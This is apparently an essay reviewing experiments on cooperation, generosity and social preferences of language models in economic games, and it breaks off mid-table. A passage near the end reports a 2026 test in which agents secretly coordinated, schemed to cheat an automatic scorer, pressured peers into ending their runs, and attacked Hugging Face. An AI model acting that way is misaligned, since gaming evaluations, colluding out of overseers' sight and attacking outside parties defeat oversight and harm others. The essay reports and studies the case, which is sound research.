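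In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a one-shot, four-player public goods game. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them all to a pool that was then doubled. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and then answer again had a similar effect.

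The researchers then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running each game 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who received double. The possible payoffs were therefore 300, 200, 100 and 0 points.

| Model | Share given in dictator game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
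|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version was less generous in every pair. The drop was large for OpenAI's and Google's models and slight for Claude in the two cooperation dilemmas. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without a dedicated reasoning mode.

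Three further games measured punishment. In one, participant B had taken points from participant C, and the model could give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from B. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. DeepSeek-R1, which had not cooperated once in either dilemma, punished B every time. It also set a higher minimum offer in the ultimatum game than DeepSeek-V3, 22 points instead of 10.

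A purely selfish player would not make these choices. The prompts left future interaction "uncertain", so a very cautious selfish player might give away a few points to protect its reputation. But reputation is a weak explanation for o1's choices, since it gave away 42% of its points on average in the dictator game and kept everything in only 16 of 100 trials.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied a longer public goods game with seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every player joined a group with or without sanctions, then received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to the group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or fining one another. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. If everyone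 contributed everything, each player could end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that human players gave in the experiment that inspired this one. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave about 14 or 15. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gave 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, which the non-reasoning models never did.

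However, o1-mini earned less than GPT-4o despite free-riding, averaging 39.8 tokens per round compared with 48.1. The results for o3-mini also complicate the claim that more reasoning means less cooperation. It contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings fell as effort rose, probably because it fined other players more often. The high-effort result comes from a single run, as does the o1-preview result, so the trend is only suggestive.

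### A selfish aim or a textbook exercise?

Newer models can reason and still cooperate, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Affonso's repeated games. In the same games, thinking mode barely changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated (26.5% of the time with it, 28.5% without). GPT-5, a reasoning model, cooperated in the first nine rounds of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games.

Most of this evidence comes from repeated play, where cooperating can raise a model's own payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-shot play is more informative, because the model reasoned at length and still cooperated 96% of the time. But in CoopEval, where the prompt told models to maximise their own points, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in one-shot games, as did Gemini with reasoning switched off. Reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for defection, and the stated goal probably matters more.

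Neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models a goal. A model needs a goal to reason about what to do, and many models seem to supply the self-interested one that game theory textbooks assume. In one of the sequences that GPT-4o wrote for itself, the final step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not asked for self-interest. In the public goods game with sanctions, groups whose cooperation collapsed appealed to the Nash equilibrium far more often than groups whose cooperation grew.

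The textbook explanation also accounts for the uneven pattern across games. A selfish aim should be clearest in the dictator game, where keeping all the points takes no strategic thought, but the reasoning models gave away between 28% and 42% of the points. Their cooperation collapsed mainly in the two games with a well-known proof that defection is dominant. The proof may therefore affect their choices more than any desire for points does.

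*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports behaviour that fits this account less well. Its agents could help one another at no cost to themselves, so there was no dilemma to recognise and no dominant move to recall. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". That may reflect a competitive aim or another routine learned from writing about negotiation. A useful experiment would be to tell reasoning models to maximise the group's total payoff. If they are solving an exercise, they should adopt the new goal as readily as the old one, but if they have a selfish aim, they should resist it.

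Answers given without reasoning also don't show a model's natural kindness, because they can shift in ways that neither generosity nor selfishness explains. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout played a social dilemma with reasoning switched off. It always cooperated when it saw no history, almost never when it saw one or two past rounds, and 99% of the time when it saw three.

### When the partner thinks alike

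The remaining test varies the partner's similarity to the model while keeping the payoffs the same. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and told them to maximise their total points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, meaning that the two reason and reach conclusions alike when they face the same strategic problem. The researchers varied this percentage from 0% to 100% and collected ten answers at each level.

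To see why the figure could matter, let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, with 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability *s* and otherwise defects. The expected payoffs are:

Cooperate: *s* × *R* + (1 − *s*) × 0 = *sR*

Defect: *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 1 = 1

Cooperating therefore yields a higher payoff when *s* is greater than 1/*R*. With *R* = 2, as in the basic game, the threshold is 50%. The researchers also ran versions with *R* = 5 and *R* = 10, where the thresholds are 20% and 10%.

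Their own model of similarity gives the same three numbers in a slightly different way. Both players start with the same move, and a player who considers changing it expects the partner to make the same change with probability *s* and otherwise to keep the original move. If both start by defecting, the calculation is the one above. If both start by cooperating, a player who switches to defection gets 1 if the partner also switches and *R* + 1 if the partner keeps cooperating. The expected payoff is *s* + (1 − *s*)(*R* + 1) = *R* + 1 − *sR*, which is less than *R* exactly when *s* is greater than 1/*R*.

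The two methods agree because, in all three versions, a lone defector gets exactly one point more than each player gets when both cooperate. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the simple rule gives a threshold of one third, but in the researchers' model mutual cooperation is stable only if similarity is at least two thirds. Below that level, a player can gain by defecting with a small probability instead of always cooperating.

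Six of the nine models behaved roughly as this calculation predicts. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity, slightly higher than the formula implies. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

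Gemini switched from defection to cooperation more sharply when it reasoned more. The researchers ran it at four levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, its cooperation rate rose gradually over several levels of similarity. At high effort, it defected below 50% similarity and cooperated above 50%, as the formula recommends. More reasoning therefore increased defection below the threshold and cooperation above it, which is better evidence of payoff reasoning than a general fall in cooperation would be.

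Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level and GPT-4o randomised throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating altogether as similarity approached 100%.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Some models did not respond to the similarity figure as a payoff maximiser would, which is to make the same choice whether told that the partner is 70% similar or 30% different. When the prompt gave the difference instead of the similarity, Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated only slightly less. But Gemma now cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Claude defected at every level.

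The researchers had dropped an earlier wording, "you are X% similar to your opponent", because models interpreted it in at least three ways that lead to different calculations. Some took it to mean a general likeness of style or values, others a correlation between answers, and others the probability that both answers came from the same distribution. Even with the final wording, a model's choice depended heavily on what it assumed about a partner who did not copy it. Most models assumed that such a partner would defect, but a few expected it to choose the opposite of their own move.

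The source of the similarity score mattered surprisingly little. In one version, the models were told that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how a partner will play. Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated the score as noise, though they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. The word "similar" itself seems to make these models somewhat more likely to cooperate.

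In a three-player public goods game, each player could contribute 1 point, which returned half a point to every player. If each of the others copies the player with probability *s*, contributing changes the player's expected payoff by −1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5*s*, or *s* − 0.5, so the threshold is 50%, as in the basic prisoner's dilemma. But DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped contributing entirely. Of the models that had responded to similarity, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%.

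The researchers also removed the numbers and gave the models only each player's ranking of the four outcomes. A ranking alone isn't enough to calculate a threshold, so the models usually assumed the standard payoffs, sometimes multiplied or shifted, and calculated from those. A student who had seen the exercise before would be expected to do the same, which is a reason to run such tests with unfamiliar payoffs.

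### Why this is a disputed kind of payoff reasoning

The players choose at the same time, so neither choice can influence the other. According to causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice causes. Defecting earns 1 point more whatever the partner does, so the player should defect at any level of similarity, even against an exact copy.

Evidential decision theory instead tells a player to compare the payoffs they can expect given each choice. If the partner is an exact copy, a player can expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so the theory favors cooperating. Critics reply that cooperating is only evidence that the partner will cooperate and does not cause it to. Defenders can answer that, for two copies of one program, it makes little sense to hold the other's choice fixed while varying one's own.

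The models' written answers contain both arguments. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that identical players would both see that defection is dominant and would both defect. Claude gave the same argument in some answers, but in others, at 80% similarity, it calculated expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. Its odd peak may therefore reflect a switch between two theories, with Claude reasoning at near-perfect similarity that two rational players must both defect.

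Constant defection in this experiment therefore does not show that a model failed to calculate. Kundu and colleagues present their formula as a description of how models behave and leave open whether an ideally rational player should follow it. They also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view the evidential theory more favourably. If that trend continues, copies of future models may cooperate with one another in one-shot games even if each pursues only its own points.

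The models' reasoning supports this interpretation. When a separate model sorted that reasoning into categories, maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration throughout, while maximising everyone's welfare was mostly absent. Such reasoning still needs checking against behaviour, partly because the prompt had set the goal here and partly because reasoning does not always explain behaviour clearly. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), for example, the model GLM 5.3 treated one counterparty noticeably differently, but its full reasoning did not clearly connect this to the relevant fact about that counterparty.

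The choices are also evidence against simple generosity. In the basic game, cooperating costs the player 1 point and gives the partner 2, whatever the partner does. A model that placed a fixed value on its partner's points would therefore cooperate equally often at 0% and at 100% similarity. The six models that went from always defecting to always cooperating were responding to something else, most likely the chance that their partner would cooperate too.

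## Caring about what others receive

Placing a fixed value on a partner's points is one way to care about what the partner gets. Economists have proposed several utility functions that include other people's payoffs, and under some of them the best choice depends on what the player expects the partner to do.

### Four kinds of social preference

The simplest is altruism, which adds a share of the partner's payoff to the player's own:

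utility = own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff

A selfish player has a *w* of 0, and a player with a *w* of 1 cares about both payoffs equally. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 2 points less than by defecting, and the partner gets 3 more. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting if 3*w* is at least 2, so *w* must be at least 2/3. A player who cooperates with a defector loses only 1 point and the partner gains 4, so a *w* of 1/4 is enough. Once *w* reaches 2/3, cooperating is the dominant choice, because it is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does.

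An altruist with a *w* between 1/4 and 2/3 cooperates with defectors, who gain a lot from it, and exploits cooperators. With a *w* of 0.5, for example, it cooperates only if it thinks the partner's chance of cooperating is 2/3 or lower. Most people and many models do the reverse. In Affonso's repeated games, Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated after its partner cooperated and almost never after its partner defected. Retaliation can be worthwhile in repeated games, so this doesn't rule out altruism, but altruism alone gives no reason to retaliate.

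Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different function in 1999. In their account, people dislike gaps between payoffs, and they may dislike being behind more than being ahead. For two players:

utility = own payoff − envy × (how far the partner is ahead) − guilt × (how far the player is ahead)

Envy and guilt are weights here, and the names carry no claim about feelings. Only one of the two gaps can be above zero at a time. The usual payoffs then turn into these utilities for the player choosing the row:

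| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 × envy |
| Defect | 5 − 5 × guilt | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 5 × guilt, which requires a guilt weight of at least 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is always worse, because the player loses a point and also falls behind. Cooperation is therefore never a dominant strategy for an inequality-averse player, and its beliefs about the partner matter.

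Suppose the guilt weight is 0.6, the envy weight is 0.5 and the partner cooperates with probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 3*q* − 2.5(1 − *q*) on average, and defecting is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Cooperating is at least as good if *q* ≥ 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. So even a player who strongly dislikes being ahead will defect unless it is fairly confident that its partner will cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the envy weight is at least as large as the guilt weight. Raising the envy weight to 0.6 to meet that assumption raises the required probability to 0.8.

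Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin argued in 2002 that many people care less about equality than about the total and about whoever has least. In their experiments, people often gave up money to make others better off even when this increased inequality. One version of their utility function is:

utility = (1 − *k*) × own payoff + *k* × [*m* × lowest payoff + (1 − *m*) × total payoff]

Here *k* is the weight on the common good relative to one's own payoff, and *m* is the share of that weight given to the worst-off player. When *m* is 0, the function reduces to simple altruism, with the same thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4. When *m* is 1, a player considers only their own payoff and the lowest payoff. Cooperating with a cooperator requires a *k* of at least 0.4, and cooperating with a defector never makes sense, since it lowers the lowest payoff from 1 to 0. When *m* is 0.5, both thresholds are 0.5,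 so a player with a *k* of at least 0.5 can cooperate without guessing what the partner will do.

These three functions depend only on who gets what. Rabin had argued in 1993 that people also respond to intentions: they want to help those who mean well by them and to hurt those who don't. His reciprocity model can be written as:

utility = own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

Kindness measures how much a player chooses to give the other, compared with what that player could have given. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is +½ for cooperating and −½ for defecting. The player values each choice at its payoff plus the partner's believed kindness multiplied by (1 + the player's own kindness). Against a partner who seems kind, cooperating is worth 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75 and defecting is worth 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25, so the player defects. Scaling down the payoffs leaves the kindness terms unchanged.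 At a quarter of the original payoffs, both choices are worth 1.5, and at smaller stakes the player cooperates with a partner who seems kind. It never cooperates with a partner it believes to be unkind.

Rabin's model therefore predicts less cooperation as stakes rise, whereas the other three predict no change when every payoff grows in proportion.

There is good evidence that people care about others' intentions. In 2003, Armin Falk and colleagues ran an ultimatum game in which proposers chose between two ways to split 10 points. About 44% of recipients rejected an offer of 2 points when the proposer could have split the points equally, but only about 9% did so when the alternative was to offer nothing, even though accepting or rejecting the offer led to the same payoffs in both cases.

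### How stable human generosity is

The dictator game has been the main source of evidence for social preferences because the recipient can't retaliate. Christoph Engel combined more than 100 such experiments in 2011 and found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, although more than a third gave nothing.

The main objection is that this generosity depends heavily on which options are available. In 2007, John List let dictators give away up to $5, and about 70% gave something. When he also let them take $1 from the other person, only about a third gave anything, and when they could take $5, about one in ten did. This is hard to explain with any utility function based on final payoffs. Someone who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking becomes possible, unless they now like taking best. Yet some of List's dictators evidently switched from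 giving a little to giving nothing.

People may give in dictator games because they want to avoid choosing the least generous option, or because they follow a norm. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) takes the second view, describing dictator giving as a way to avoid the psychological discomfort of departing from an equal split.

People also give less when they can avoid knowing how their choice affects the other person. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. The researchers then hid the other person's payoffs, so that the $6 option might or might not hurt the recipient, and let dictators reveal them for free. Nearly half chose not to. When the hidden payoffs were the same as the original ones, fewer than 40%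 of dictators chose the equal split.

A third line of experiments replaced the partner with a computer. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2016) told participants in a public goods game that they were playing with computers. Many still contributed more when the computers contributed more, as people do in human groups. These participants can't have been trying to help anybody. Some had misunderstood the game and thought matching the others' contributions would earn them more.

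Defenders of social preferences have decent replies. List's dictators took only about half of the $5 on average when they could have taken all of it. More than half of the participants in the hidden version chose to look, and a person with no concern for the recipient would have no reason to avoid the information. In 2002, Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban compared how much people contributed when grouped with other people and when grouped with computers. They attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion, which leaves the other half to be explained by something else. People also accept low offers from a computer more readily than from a person, so they don't generally mistake one for the other.

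The replies support the existence of social preferences better than any particular estimate of how much weight people put on others' payoffs. A dictator who gives 28% in one experiment may well take money in another. The same caution applies to models, perhaps even more so, because the recipient in most prompts is imaginary and nobody receives the money.

### Near-equal splits in the dictator game

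In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted Fehr and Schmidt's function to the choices of ten open language models. The recipient could refuse the dictator's offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot, so a selfish dictator should offer nothing.

They also ran a control, the pie game, in which one player divides the pot and the other picks a share. A selfish player and a fair one would both divide the pot equally, and the models they tested in this game almost always did. The models could evidently follow a simple allocation problem when self-interest and fairness favored the same choice.

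In the dictator game, the researchers varied the prompt's point of view. Some prompts addressed the model as the dictator, others described the game from outside and asked the model to play Player A, and others asked it only to advise Player A. The table shows the estimated share of the pot offered in each version, along with the guilt and envy weights that make the models' offers most probable. The weights are converted to ordinary numbers from the logarithms the researchers report.

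| Model | Advising | Addressed as "you" | Playing Player A | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53.3% | 50.9% | 54.0% | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3% | 53.9% | 44.9% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8% | 36.1% | 44.3% | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6% | 48.5% | 48.6% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8% | 15.9% | 43.7% | 1.53 | 2.09 |
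| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7% | 29.2% | 51.2% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1% | 46.4% | 44.5% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5% | 19.5% | 1.5% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Most of the models offered close to half when they played Player A. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, as Fehr and Schmidt's function predicts. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so the researchers could not fit weights for it. They cite a review of human experiments that puts both weights between 0.4 and 0.5, and conclude that nearly all these models are more averse to inequality than people are.

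That conclusion is probably too strong. When a dictator hands over one point, its payoff falls by 1 and the gap falls by 2, so giving is worthwhile whenever the guilt weight exceeds 0.5. Any weight above that level predicts an equal split, and the exact estimate depends on how widely the offers scatter around that split. A guilt weight above 1 also implies, oddly, that the player would rather destroy its own money than stay ahead, even if nobody else gained. Fehr and Schmidt excluded weights that high for this reason, yet every fitted model except Llama 4 Maverick has a weight above 1. An experiment that let the models burn money would test the estimates directly, and I expect it would show that many of the estimates are wrong.

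The prompt's point of view also affected how much the model gave. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended keeping almost everything when it advised the dictator, offered 16% when the prompt addressed it as the dictator, and offered 44% as Player A. No single guilt weight fits all three results. An adviser may reasonably put the client first, so the low recommendations are compatible with a social preference. The gap between "you" and "Player A" is harder to explain, because the model makes the same choice for itself in both versions.

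The models' explanations suggest that some were confused in much the same way as human participants. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by noting that recipients commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but it is irrelevant here because a refusal costs the dictator nothing. Gemma 3 made the same mistake while acting selfishly, as it expected the recipient to take something over nothing. Cook and colleagues found that the models often drew on the academic literature, and both replies look like imperfect recall of accounts of the ultimatum game.

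### Disguises, personas and changes inside the model

If a model prefers equal payoffs, it should still prefer them when the same payoffs are presented in a different story. Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer to sell a position at a discount to an institutional buyer, and if the buyer refuses, the trader still gets the full value. The discount corresponds to the gift in the original game. Offers generally fell towards zero as the story became more technical and anonymous, and both Llama 4 models stopped giving anything in the currency versions.

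People also give less to strangers than to those they feel close to, so a person might be less generous to a bank too. But the models' reasoning points to a second cause, since the disguise seemed to make them rely less on what they had learned about dictator games. In either case, the fitted weights describe how a model divides a pot in an experiment and would poorly predict how it prices a trade.

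Personas had much less effect. The researchers took 60 fictional people from a public dataset, with details such as age, occupation and education, and asked the models to think like them. For Gemma 3, the choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in offers, and personas with a background in business, education or the sciences gave less. For the other models, it explained less than 6%. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, still offered 45% and justified the offer in an accountant's terms. One reason it gave was to offer the recipient "an incentive to accept", although it had just stated that it would keep the whole pot if the recipient refused.

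The last method changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent". The difference between the activations for the two prompts gives a control vector, which researchers can add to the activations during a new task. Using the vector to push the model towards self-interest moved its offers in the ordinary dictator game towards zero, while pushing it towards fairness moved them towards half. With a strong enough push, even Gemma 3 made more equal offers.

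The researchers had built the vector entirely from the currency version of the game, so it captured something more general than the wording of one prompt. The vector may strengthen concern for the recipient, or it may have much the same effect as telling the model to be fair.

### Offers above one half

Fear of rejection can explain many generous offers in the ultimatum game, but it can hardly explain an offer of more than half. Inequality aversion can't explain such an offer either, because the proposer gives up money and ends up with less than the responder.

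Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found many such offers in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a Becker Friedman Institute working paper. They had six models divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI, with 50 answers for each combination. The table shows the average share offered and how many percentage points it changed when one feature of the game changed.

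| Model | Average offer | Stakes ten times higher | Responder is human | Advising a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.3 | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −5.1 | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | −1.8 | −71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | +12.9 | −5.3 |

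People typically offer slightly more than 40%. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B offered well over half on average, and Llama 3.3 70B gave away nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback has made some models too polite, though they did not compare models before and after that training.

Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour as an adviser suggests another explanation. With $10 at stake and an AI responder, its estimated offer was 92% when it played for itself but 20% when it advised a person, who could spend the money. A language model has no use for money, so giving it away may not be a sacrifice. The model's large offers are therefore weak evidence of altruism, which means giving up something of value.

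Four of the six models offered smaller shares as the stakes rose. Altruism and inequality aversion don't predict this on their own, because they treat 40% of $10 and 40% of $10,000 alike. Rabin's form of reciprocity does predict it, and so does self-interest if the proposer expects few people to reject 20% of $10,000. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed with the stakes, and Gemma's rose, which neither explanation predicts.

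Four models also offered more to a human responder than to an AI, while Gemma offered much less. A utility function that contains only payoffs does not distinguish between human and AI partners. The function could include a different weight for each kind of partner, or the models may have expected people to reject more offers. The dictator game would separate these two explanations, because the recipient cannot reject the offer.

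### Regard for other models

Asking a model to divide money in a prompt is a weak test of its concern for others. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) instead gave models ordinary work and observed how they treated other models while working. The paper defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another being for its own sake, whether or not it is useful. It leaves open whether language models have any welfare.

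The study tested five models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings. In one, the model managed a second model that had received hostile comments on its code, and could comfort it or complain about the reviewer. In another, it shared a queue for computing jobs with an agent that could not start work unless the model gave up some of its own places. In a third, it received a message from a peer struggling with a mathematical proof, and in a fourth, it was asked to build an experiment that might distress the model being studied. The other three involved sharing a software pipeline, buying resources, and monitoring a conversation between two agents.

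Averaged over all seven, Claude showed regard 38% of the time and the others between 27% and 32%. The researchers did this work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The individual results also varied a good deal. Grok, second lowest overall, was the most willing to give up its own jobs for a coworker. Claude was more inclined to offer comfort than to share resources, and GPT was the opposite. Only sharing resources resembles a payment in a social dilemma, since offering comfort requires giving up very little.

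The roles also mattered. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subordinate in 43% of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14%. When acting as managers, the models may treat themselves as more responsible for the other person, or they may follow a rule about what managers should do.

### What changed Claude's behaviour

Concern for others should weaken as the downside of helping grows, and Claude's did. While monitoring a hostile exchange between two agents, Claude was told in the prompt that intervening would leave a certain number of other conversations unreviewed. It always intervened when that number was below three, and less often as the number rose towards 200. This result comes from the three of six conversations in which this number affected Claude's decision. Intervening also left Claude itself no worse off, so the experiment measured how Claude weighed one group against another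 more than how much it would give up to help.

A second test did involve a sacrifice, since Claude had to abandon its own task to help a peer. The peer's message expressed one of five levels of distress. Claude kept working when the distress was moderate or lower, but nearly always stopped to help at the two highest levels. A player that put a fixed weight on the peer's welfare would behave this way if it took greater distress to mean that the peer would benefit more from help.

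Claude was also more protective of larger models. When the researchers asked it to build experiments on 66 models, it voiced more concern about experiments on larger ones (rank correlation 0.86). Once size was known, a model's ability did not help predict how much concern Claude voiced. In one case, Claude's explanation was that a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was too small for lying to it to matter.

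The effect of a recipient's name is harder to justify. Claude and Gemini both showed more regard for models from their own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. To find out why, Cassel and colleagues gave some recipients a false label in the setting where agents bought resources. Claude shared in 51% of cases with GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, but in only 15% with Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The researchers found a clear effect from the label but detected none from the recipient's actual model.

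Claude rarely gave the label as a reason. It usually said it was maximising efficiency when it shared with an agent labelled Claude, and focusing on its own task when it refused one labelled as another model. It also rated the two models as about equally capable, so a difference in expected usefulness probably doesn't explain the gap in sharing.

Favouring one's own group is compatible with a social preference, and people do it too. But a single weight on "the other player" would be misleading, since Claude's generosity in this setting more than tripled with a change of name. Group favouritism also makes the result of Kundu and colleagues harder to interpret. Their models cooperated with partners described as similar, which may be because they predicted what a similar partner would do or because they valued its points more.

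Cassel and colleagues call the welfare regard they measured "apparent" because the same behaviour could have other causes. A model that shares its resources might be serving some larger goal. One that adds safeguards to an experiment might be avoiding anything that resembles harm, whoever is affected. Comforting a colleague could be a human custom the model picked up from text, and helping that colleague could extend its habit of helping users. The researchers also had to assume that what is good for a person, such as kindness or finishing a task, is good for a model.

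### Agents that gave up their own chances

A striking case of apparent self-sacrifice comes from a cybersecurity test rather than a study of cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large test in which each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

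Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve, and together they looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. Some ran what METR calls self-risking experiments. Several, for example, volunteered to shut down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would load in its place. If it didn't, the agent would almost certainly fail its own task, but the others would learn something. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs this way.

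This apparent altruism often required less sacrifice than it seems. Some agents looked for recruits that had little of their budget left. One recruiter argued that its target had already seen a forbidden answer and so would suffer "NO scoring value loss", while the experiment would save hundreds. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen such an answer. An agent that accepted this argument thought it was giving up almost nothing, so caring even slightly about the others' success would have been enough for it to agree.

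Pressure played a part too. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes a case from METR's investigation in which an agent doubted that giving up its remaining time was worthwhile, but did so after others repeatedly encouraged it. Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin hypothesizes that the agents may have been too eager to please, may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or may have learned in training to pursue a shared reward.

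METR reports that agents joined the attack because they thought the research would be widely useful and because they had "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". A method that fooled the scorer would also have helped many of the agents themselves, so some of their motivation was self-interest. The agents that ended their own runs couldn't benefit this way. They may have cared about the others, but Cassel and colleagues point out that these agents may instead have regarded the whole group as themselves, in which case no agent was making a sacrifice for anyone else.

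## Following a norm

A model can also cooperate without giving any weight to what others receive. It may follow a rule that defecting is wrong, much as people queue in a shop even when they could push in without consequences.

### What makes a rule a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential definition of social norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others think they ought to. Fear of punishment may strengthen the second belief, but the definition doesn't require such fear. If people lose either belief, they may stop following a norm that they still know.

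In 2009, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested which expectation matters more by telling dictators what earlier participants had done, what they thought a dictator ought to do, or both. When the two conflicted, what others had done predicted the dictators' choices, and what others approved of added little to the prediction.

For language models, it helps to define norms broadly enough to include rules that a player follows regardless of what others do. Bicchieri would call these personal moral rules, and a model may well learn some of them in training.

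Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, turn the idea into a utility function:

utility = value of own payoff + γ × appropriateness of the action

Appropriateness runs from −1 for an action people agree is wrong to +1 for one they agree is right. The weight γ (gamma) measures how much the player cares about appropriateness, and a player with a γ of 0 considers only the payoff. The second term depends on the action, whereas the corresponding term in most models of social preference depends on who ends up with what.

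Suppose that cooperating has an appropriateness of +1, defecting has −1, and the player values each point at 1. Defecting then carries a fixed cost of 2γ. If γ is 1, the cost is 2 points, and the usual payoffs turn into these utilities:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
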